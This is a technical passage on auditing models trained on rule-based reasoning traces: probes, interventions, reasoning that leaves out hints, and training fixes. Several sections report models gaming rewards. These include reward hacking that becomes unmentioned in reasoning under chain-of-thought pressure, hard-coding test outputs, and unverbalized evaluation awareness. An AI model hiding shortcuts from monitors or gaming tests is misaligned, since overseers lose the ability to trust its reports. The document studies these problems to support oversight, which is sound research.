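Neither control helps if the property always coincides with something else in the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify which of three types of reasoning a question required. The probes were right every time, but each type came from a different dataset. When the researchers removed information about question format from the activations, accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the probes had detected only format. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the removed information included the name of the dataset, which identifies the type of reasoning exactly. Accuracy would have fallen even if the network did represent the types. An auditor can avoid the problem by using pairs of sentences from the same source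 that differ only in the negation.

For step 4, one option is to reflect the activations:

$$h' = h-2\,\big((h-\mu)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

where μ is the average activation and w has length one. This moves a sentence from the "denied" side of the average to the "affirmed" side and leaves everything else about h unchanged. The auditor first lets the student write its trace, then keeps that text fixed and applies the reflection only while the student computes its answer. If the answer changes from False to True, the change can't have come through the wording of the trace. A second run, with the reflection applied from the start, shows whether the trace would have changed too.

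The auditor needs to compare w with random directions of the same size, because a large enough disturbance can change an answer whatever its direction. The auditor also has to rule out that w represents the answer False rather than negation, since most denied claims in the training data have that answer. One useful test is "No study has found that quadriplegia causes magnesium deficiency", where the right answer is False with or without the negation because the sentence isn't about magnesium causing quadriplegia. Reversing w should leave that answer unchanged if w represents negation, but change it to True if w represents the answer.

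### A readable variable may go unused

A pre-trained language model has to represent negation to predict ordinary text. So a student that copies the rule's mistake and answers True for the magnesium sentence may still contain a clear signal that the sentence is negated. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with artificial tasks that probes could extract properties with high accuracy even when the task didn't need them. For the same reason, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats a probe's result as evidence only of when information becomes available, unless a successful intervention accompanies it. Attention shares, like those in the DriveMind study, have the same weakness.

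A failed intervention is not conclusive either. The network may hold the same information in several places, or the altered activations may be so unlike normal ones that later layers no longer work properly.

### Models trained to follow a crude rule on request

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had learned both a crude rule and the right answers. They were testing ways around the problem in the vault example, where a reporter may learn to say what its supervisor would believe. They fine-tuned eight pre-trained models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but came from a simple rule that was often wrong when the name was "Bob".

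The researchers trained probes on activations from Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of a gap in AUROC each method recovered, from the score of a probe that had learned Bob's answers up to the score of a probe trained and tested on the truth in Alice's contexts. The measure for weak-to-strong students is similar but uses accuracy instead of AUROC. The best method recovered 89% of the gap.

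In a harder test, the probe learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to classify the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75%. Results for individual tasks varied:

| Question | Rule behind Bob's answer | Gap recovered on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 92% |
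| Does one sentence contradict another? | Yes if the second contains a word such as "no" or "never" | 86% |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high | 81% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes if it appears in the accompanying text | 40% |

The last figure is less reliable because those models behaved much the same under both names. The top two rows are the most relevant, since Bob's rules for them are the kind a heuristic labeller might use. Evidently, a model can be trained to give such a rule's answers without losing its knowledge of better answers.

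Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. An auditor who probes only the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks the better knowledge.

These models are almost the reverse of a student with a hidden gain, because under Bob's name the network represents the truth but gives the crude answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowledge can survive training on a rule, but not that the network uses that knowledge in its answers. When Mallen and colleagues reflected activations, using the direction between the average activations for true and false statements changed the models' outputs far more than using the direction from logistic regression, so an auditor should prefer the first direction for step 4. But the interventions had relatively little effect in the middle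 layers, where that direction gave its most dependable readings.

### A chess network that contains the old rules' concepts

Researchers can look for a rule system's concepts inside a stronger game-playing network. The chess program Stockfish 8 scored positions using a largely hand-written evaluation function, with separate scores for factors such as king safety and piece mobility. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), beat Stockfish 8 convincingly.

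McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict Stockfish's scores from AlphaZero's activations on 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets. From the tenth layer of a well-trained network, the probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score, but early in training it accounted for very little. Some of Stockfish's concepts, including threats and the imbalance of material, were easiest to predict from early layers and harder to predict from later ones, perhaps because the network had used them to compute something else.

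The researchers examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the prediction was more favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out exchanges before scoring the resulting positions. AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures itself, so its activations contained information that the hand-written score left out.

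This suggests a way to find candidate variables for step 1. An auditor can train a probe to predict the rule system's output from the student's activations, then look for what the largest errors have in common. The analogy is limited because AlphaZero never learned from Stockfish and writes no reasons. McGrath and colleagues also say their probes measure only correlation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) went further by testing whether a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex could use a concept to win games, as well as whether it encoded the concept.

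### Answers and hints that reasoning models leave out

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, applied probes to three models that write out their reasoning. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept only cases where a keyword filter found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. Their probes identified the hinted option from activations at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time for two of the models, while guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time.

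For one model and type of hint, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to guessing in the middle and 95% at the end. The hint seems to become relevant again as the model approaches its answer. But the probes also recovered the hint when the model had rejected it, so these figures show only that the hint could be read from the network and don't establish that it influenced the answer.

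The researchers' main test measures the hint's influence more directly. When a model chose the hinted option, they compared this with its answer to the same question without the hint to determine whether the hint had changed its choice. Probes trained to make this distinction from activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer. Probes using activations from before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A stronger language model might have narrowed the difference. The probes were also non-linear, and Mirtaheri and Belkin did not intervene on the information the probes detected.

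In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict five models' final answers to yes-or-no questions from their activations just before they began reasoning. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on three tasks, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. They then intervened by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote, which changed answers more often than adding random directions did.

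In one case, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Another language model classified the reasoning in a random sample of 200 changed answers. In 40, the stated premises were true but didn't support the answer. In 47, the model had invented a false premise that did support it. Most of the rest were incoherent. The 40 resemble the cases an auditor would look for in step 4, where the answer changes but the reasons stay sound. However, Cox and colleagues applied the change to the answer as well as the reasoning, so they may have altered the final choice directly.

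They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. On one task, a probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC above 0.9, yet adding the probe's direction barely changed those answers. An auditor can therefore read this information but can't show that the model uses it.

In much bigger reasoning models, how far the text lagged behind the model's internal answer depended heavily on task difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes for the final answer with a language model that read the reasoning so far. It measured how differently the two methods' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, where zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, which mainly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On the easier questions, the answer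 was available internally well before the text revealed it.

Ordinary linear probes performed near chance in this experiment, while the successful probes combined activations from many tokens. The information may therefore still be present when a linear probe finds nothing at one token. Interrupting the model and asking for its answer gave results similar to the probes' (0.505 and 0.010) and doesn't require access to activations. Both methods reveal what the model will answer, but an auditor of a rule-trained student also needs to find the factor behind the answer.

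### Finding the variable and labelling it

Like the tests on outputs, a probe tests only for what its user has thought of. It may also mislead. If one hospital treats the sickest patients, a probe for the severity of an infection may appear to succeed when the student is responding to the style of that hospital's notes.

Some methods reduce the guesswork. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged cases where the pattern looked unusual. Without training on any of Bob's questions, the best detectors distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An auditor could similarly start from cases where the rules' reasons are enough and flag other cases that the student processes differently, although the flag wouldn't identify the cause. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions two other methods, LatentQA and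 Activation Oracles, that train decoders to interpret activations. Their output could suggest a variable, which the auditor would still have to test. The variable might be one that no person has named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, and four grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated them.

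Supervised probes also need labels, and some labels require expertise. Almost anyone can mark negated sentences, but only a clinician can judge how severe an infection is from a patient's notes. Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that trains without labels, by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation are opposites. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from easy questions and 15% when it learned from all questions, and it still needed some labels to determine which end of the direction meant "true". The supervised probes' success on harder questions is more encouraging, because it suggests that labels for clear cases may be enough.

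It is uncertain how far these findings apply to an ordinary student of a rule system. Half of the quirky models' training consisted of correct answers under Alice's name, which favored keeping the truth in a readable form. Training a student only on a rule's decisions doesn't favor this. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study a model that always relies on something other than the truth and goes wrong only where nobody can check.

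A factor that a model's stated reasoning omits can be hard to detect inside the network, even when the model was built for studying it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports on a model trained so that researchers could study unstated awareness of being tested. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another reached 0.931 on one benchmark, and an auditor who tested it only there would have trusted it, but its median was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

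## Training choices that keep reasons and answers together

If the student repeats the rules' errors, or corrects them while still giving the rules' reasons, training it on more of the same traces won't help. The developer has to change which examples the student sees, who writes its reasons, or what the training rewards. None of the experiments in this section used a rule system as the teacher, so applying their results to one is partly inference.

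### Using the rules only where they are reliable

A rule that mishandles negated sentences can still be a good teacher for other sentences. Gao and colleagues applied this idea by hand when they assigned each type of driving scene to the planner that had driven it best. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, automate it for teachers that are language models:

1. Give the teacher questions with known answers and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
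2. Train a small network to predict that mark from the teacher's internal activations at the last token of its answer. The prediction is a trust score between 0 and 1.
3. Have the teacher answer new questions for which there are no gold labels, and score each answer.
4. Train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

They tried eight pairs of teacher and student on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. In one pair, the teacher was right 52.6% of the time. Its much larger student scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on a random sample of the teacher's answers and 87.1% after training on the trusted ones. Training on the same number of gold labels gave 87.0%. Trusted answers were statistically as good as gold labels in five of the eight pairs, better in one and worse in two. The results for chess puzzles were more mixed, and one student reached 41.2%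 with trusted moves, compared with 52.9% with gold ones.

The method needs gold labels for questions in the same format, because the scores became less reliable when the format changed. It also needs the teacher's activations, which a rule program doesn't have. A developer could instead train the scorer on the input text and on what the program records, such as which rule fired and whether other rules gave the same answer. The gold-labelled set would have to include cases from the blind spot. Without them, the scorer would not learn to score the small rule about chemicals and diseases lower on negated sentences than on others.

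Uzunoğlu and colleagues also offer a way to set the cut-off. Suppose that n gold-labelled cases score above it, and the teacher is wrong on a share r̂ of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate above that cut-off is no more than

$$U=\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ at 0.05 and no errors found, it takes 150 cases to show that the error rate is below 10% and about 15,000 to show that it is below 1%. The 3/n rule used earlier needs only 300 cases for 1% when no errors are found. In the demonstration, a 10% limit on the error rate meant discarding about 84% of the teacher's answers. In chess, the remaining examples were mostly the easier ones.

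Trust scores measure only how reliable an answer is, so a trace can pass the filter with a bad reason. Given "Quadriplegia has many causes, but magnesium isn't one of them", the small rule outputs False because the disease comes before "causes". The trace would pass because the answer is right, even though the reason is irrelevant. Filtering also leaves the student with no examples of how to reason in the blind spot. The student may answer correctly there from its own knowledge but still write about word order, the only kind of reason it has learned to give. Filtering should therefore reduce inherited errors, but it could increase hidden gains.

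### Correcting the reasons along with the answers

Gold labels from the blind spot give the student the examples that filtering removes. In the CheXpert++ relabelling, about a thousand labels noticeably improved the student, but that student wrote no reasons. When the training data contain traces, the developer also has to decide what to do with the trace before each corrected answer.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 of the small rule's traces, and 300 of them lead to wrong answers about negated sentences. Each trace initially matches its answer because the same program produced both. If the developer corrects only the answers, those 300 traces will still lead to the wrong ones. A replay test on the training data would then match 97% of the answers instead of all of them, and every mismatch would involve a negated sentence. These examples teach the student to override its trace, so correcting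 only the answers can widen the gap between its reasons and its answers.

If someone can name the missing variable, the simplest repair may be to add it to the rules and run them again. Each of the 300 traces would gain a line such as "The sentence denies the claim", and its answer would follow from its reasons again. Some variables, such as the severity of an infection, are too hard to write as a rule, so an expert has to add the missing line by hand, which takes longer than choosing a label. Another option is to remove the trace and keep only the answer, but this is best limited to a few cases, since Twist and colleagues found that models trained on answers alone quickly began to write complete traces less often.

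A language model can also do much of the rewriting. In *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the student, Qwen3-8B, answers questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. It makes four attempts at each question, and the researchers keep the most promising. A second model then edits that attempt's reasoning to fit the passages. If the attempt reached the wrong answer, the second model also receives the right one and repairs the reasoning to reach it. A frozen copy of the original student reads each version along with the question and passages. The researchers discard versions from which it can't give the right answer, and train the student on the one that makes that answer most probable.

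The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, and on 2Wiki, a similar benchmark that the student did not train on.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| Full method | 58.4% | 68.6% |
| Full method without repairs to failed attempts | 57.7% | 62.6% |
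| Full method, but the second model doesn't see the student's attempt | 55.4% | 48.3% |
| Full method, but with the loss on answers only | 57.3% | 41.7% |

Training on answers alone greatly improved the student on familiar questions but made it worse on new ones. The same happened to two of the three other students the researchers tested. Repairing the reasoning in failed attempts made almost no difference on MuSiQue but added six points on 2Wiki. A developer who tests only on familiar inputs could therefore conclude that correcting the reasons has little benefit.

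In the last row, the student trained on the same traces as in the full method but learned to predict only the answers that followed them. It probably did poorly because it never learned to write such traces, so in use its answers had to follow a different kind of text.

These scores measure only the student's answers, not whether those answers depend on its written reasons. Li and colleagues also warn that their frozen reader, which sees the question and passages, doesn't establish that each step is correct.

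### Whether a more natural trace is a truer one

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) aims to make reasoning traces resemble the student's own style. A generator network learns to reconstruct the reasoning of models from the student's family, given the conversation and the final answer. A critic network learns to distinguish genuine traces from generated ones, and the two then train against each other. After training, the generator receives an answer from a different teacher and writes reasoning that ends in that answer.

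Wang trained two copies of a nine-billion-parameter model on 5,000 answers to coding tasks from Anthropic's Fable 5. One copy learned from Fable 5's own reasoning and the other from generated reasoning. The copy trained on generated reasoning scored higher on two coding benchmarks, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+.

The difference on HumanEval+ is not reliable. Each result comes from a single training run, and the copy trained on Fable 5's reasoning was ten points ahead earlier in training, then fell to 33.5% late in training before recovering. The difference on MBPP+ is more convincing because the copy trained on generated traces scored higher at all five checkpoints, though the paper also advertises a service that supplies such traces.

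Another language model estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real traces averaged 0.66, generated ones averaged 0.68, and the generated traces that the critic selected from each set of four averaged 0.82. Because the selected imitations scored higher than the real traces, a high score can't mean that a trace is true. Wang describes the figures as measures of authenticity, not correctness.

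The source of the answer matters a lot when the teacher is crude. Suppose a developer gives Wang's generator the sentence "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia" and the small rule's answer, True. The generator must then write natural-sounding reasoning that ends in True, whether or not that answer is correct. LeAct's filter has the same weakness, since it favours arguments that make the teacher's answer more probable. Li and colleagues' method avoids this by starting from verified answers, so it needs gold labels.

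Even a sound trace in the student's own style may not be faithful. In both methods, another model writes or edits the text before the student learns from it, so the text can't be a record of how the trained student will reach its answers. The student might find familiar reasoning easier to use, but neither experiment edited the student's traces to see whether its answers changed. Free prose also makes the replay test harder, so a developer who wants natural explanations could keep the rules' facts in fixed lines above them.

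### Using the weaker system as a critic

The developer can also let the student write its own reasoning and use the weaker system only to comment on it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, call their version on-policy critique distillation. The strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers keep a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism is relevant and useful. They then train the strong model to behave without the criticism as it would with it:

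$$\mathcal L=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the question, y the original attempt and f the criticism. KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities without the criticism are from its probabilities with the criticism, and training treats the probabilities with the criticism as fixed targets. The weak model's wording is never a target, so this training doesn't push the student toward the weak model's vocabulary.

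A critic can help a model that is much better at the task. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a strong model solved 43 on its first attempt and 45 after revising in response to criticism from a model that solved only 24. Training on criticisms raised average accuracy at following instructions from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The science test had only 121 questions, and using it to choose the best of ten checkpoints makes the gain look larger.

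Criticism can also make answers worse. When the researchers deliberately reused criticisms that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the strong model found a correct answer within four attempts on 68.2% of a set of science questions, compared with 74.7% without criticism.

A rule system could act as the critic by reporting its own answer and the facts behind it. For the negated magnesium sentence, it would report that the chemical comes first and that the rule's output is True. This comment might push the student towards the wrong answer, and the developer would still need a gold label to discard it. Checking the revised answer also doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound.

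Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the weak teacher even less control. Their student learns from a program that checks its answers, and the teacher affects only the size of certain updates. If g is the update that the checker calls for at one token and d is the direction in which the teacher's own training changed its preferences, the student's update becomes

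$$\tilde g = g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

When g is zero, the teacher has no influence. The students reached their teachers' level in 33% to 67% fewer updates than with the checker alone, and could then surpass it. Their responses stayed closer in style to those of models trained without a teacher. The method doesn't apply directly to rules, because finding d requires versions of a neural teacher from before and after its training.

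### Rewarding or penalising the written reasons

Rewarding the student for good reasons or penalising it for bad ones is risky. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives an example. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. It tracked reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended.

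During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the true number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Of these, the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in wording therefore greatly overstates the fall in shortcuts that a reader could have found. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

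A developer could cause a similar problem by turning the replay test into a reward, which the student earns whenever the rules, run on its stated facts, produce its answer. For the negated magnesium sentence, the true facts make the small rule output True. A student that answers False can earn the reward only by misstating the word order. The rules need a variable for negation before such a reward makes sense, and a separate check should compare the stated facts with the input. The developer should also keep some tests out of training, because a student can learn to pass any test that earns it a reward.

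Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward, but not the reward itself. In one method, the answer can't draw directly on the prompt during each reinforcement-learning update, so relevant information has to pass through the reasoning. In another, the model calculates its answer as usual, but training doesn't strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer. They tested these and two related methods on arithmetic questions with a hint that was right 75% of the time, and on code repair, where a model could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. The methods made such behaviour more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

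This approach suits a student that gives right answers after the rules' wrong reasons, because it makes the answer less able to bypass the trace. If the answer depends mainly on the trace, a trace that mentions only word order will tend to lead to the wrong answer, and one that mentions the negation will earn more reward. But the student could encode the information in a form that no reader would recognise. Reinforcement learning on mazes sometimes made traces less valid while the answers improved, so the developer should repeat the replay test afterwards. Both methods use more computation and memory than ordinary training.

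### Labelling the rules' account

If producing better reasons is impractical, the developer can keep the rules' account and label it as such. The student doesn't need to write this account, because the rule program can run beside the student and supply its own trace, which is certain to describe the rules correctly. For the negated magnesium sentence, a reader would see the rule's facts and its output, True, followed by the student's answer, False, and a note that the two disagree.

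The label prevents readers from mistaking the rules' reasons for the student's, and it requires no gold labels. It doesn't explain why the student disagreed with the rules. The student may also reach the same answer for different reasons, so the label should identify the source of the explanation even when the answers match. The rule program still needs its usual inputs, so a driving planner that relies on exact distances from a simulator can't run in a car that has only cameras.

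Some students need to write the rules' steps to calculate their answers, as Gao and colleagues' driving model seemed to. The developer can then keep the student's text but label it as an imitation of the rules' calculation. Readers may overlook the label, especially since people in the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues found short rule-based traces the most helpful for understanding a model's conclusions.

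### Choosing after the tests

The right choice depends on what the tests found and whether gold labels are available.

| What the tests showed | What to change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The student repeats errors caused by a variable that someone can write as a rule | Add the variable to the rules and generate the traces again | Correction rate on new gold-labelled cases from the blind spot |
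| The student repeats errors that no simple rule would fix | Remove the rules' examples from the blind spot and add gold answers with expert reasons | Correction rate there and breakage rate elsewhere |
| The student's answers are right, but its stated facts lead the rules to a wrong answer | Correct the reasons in the training data, not just the answers | Replay test on the corrected cases, with the stated facts checked against the input |
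| The stated reasons are sound, but editing them doesn't change the answer | Use reinforcement learning that weakens the direct route from input to answer | Edit test, then replay test |
| There is a gap, but no budget for gold labels | Show the rules' account under its own name and send important disagreements to a person | Whether readers understand whose reasons they are reading |
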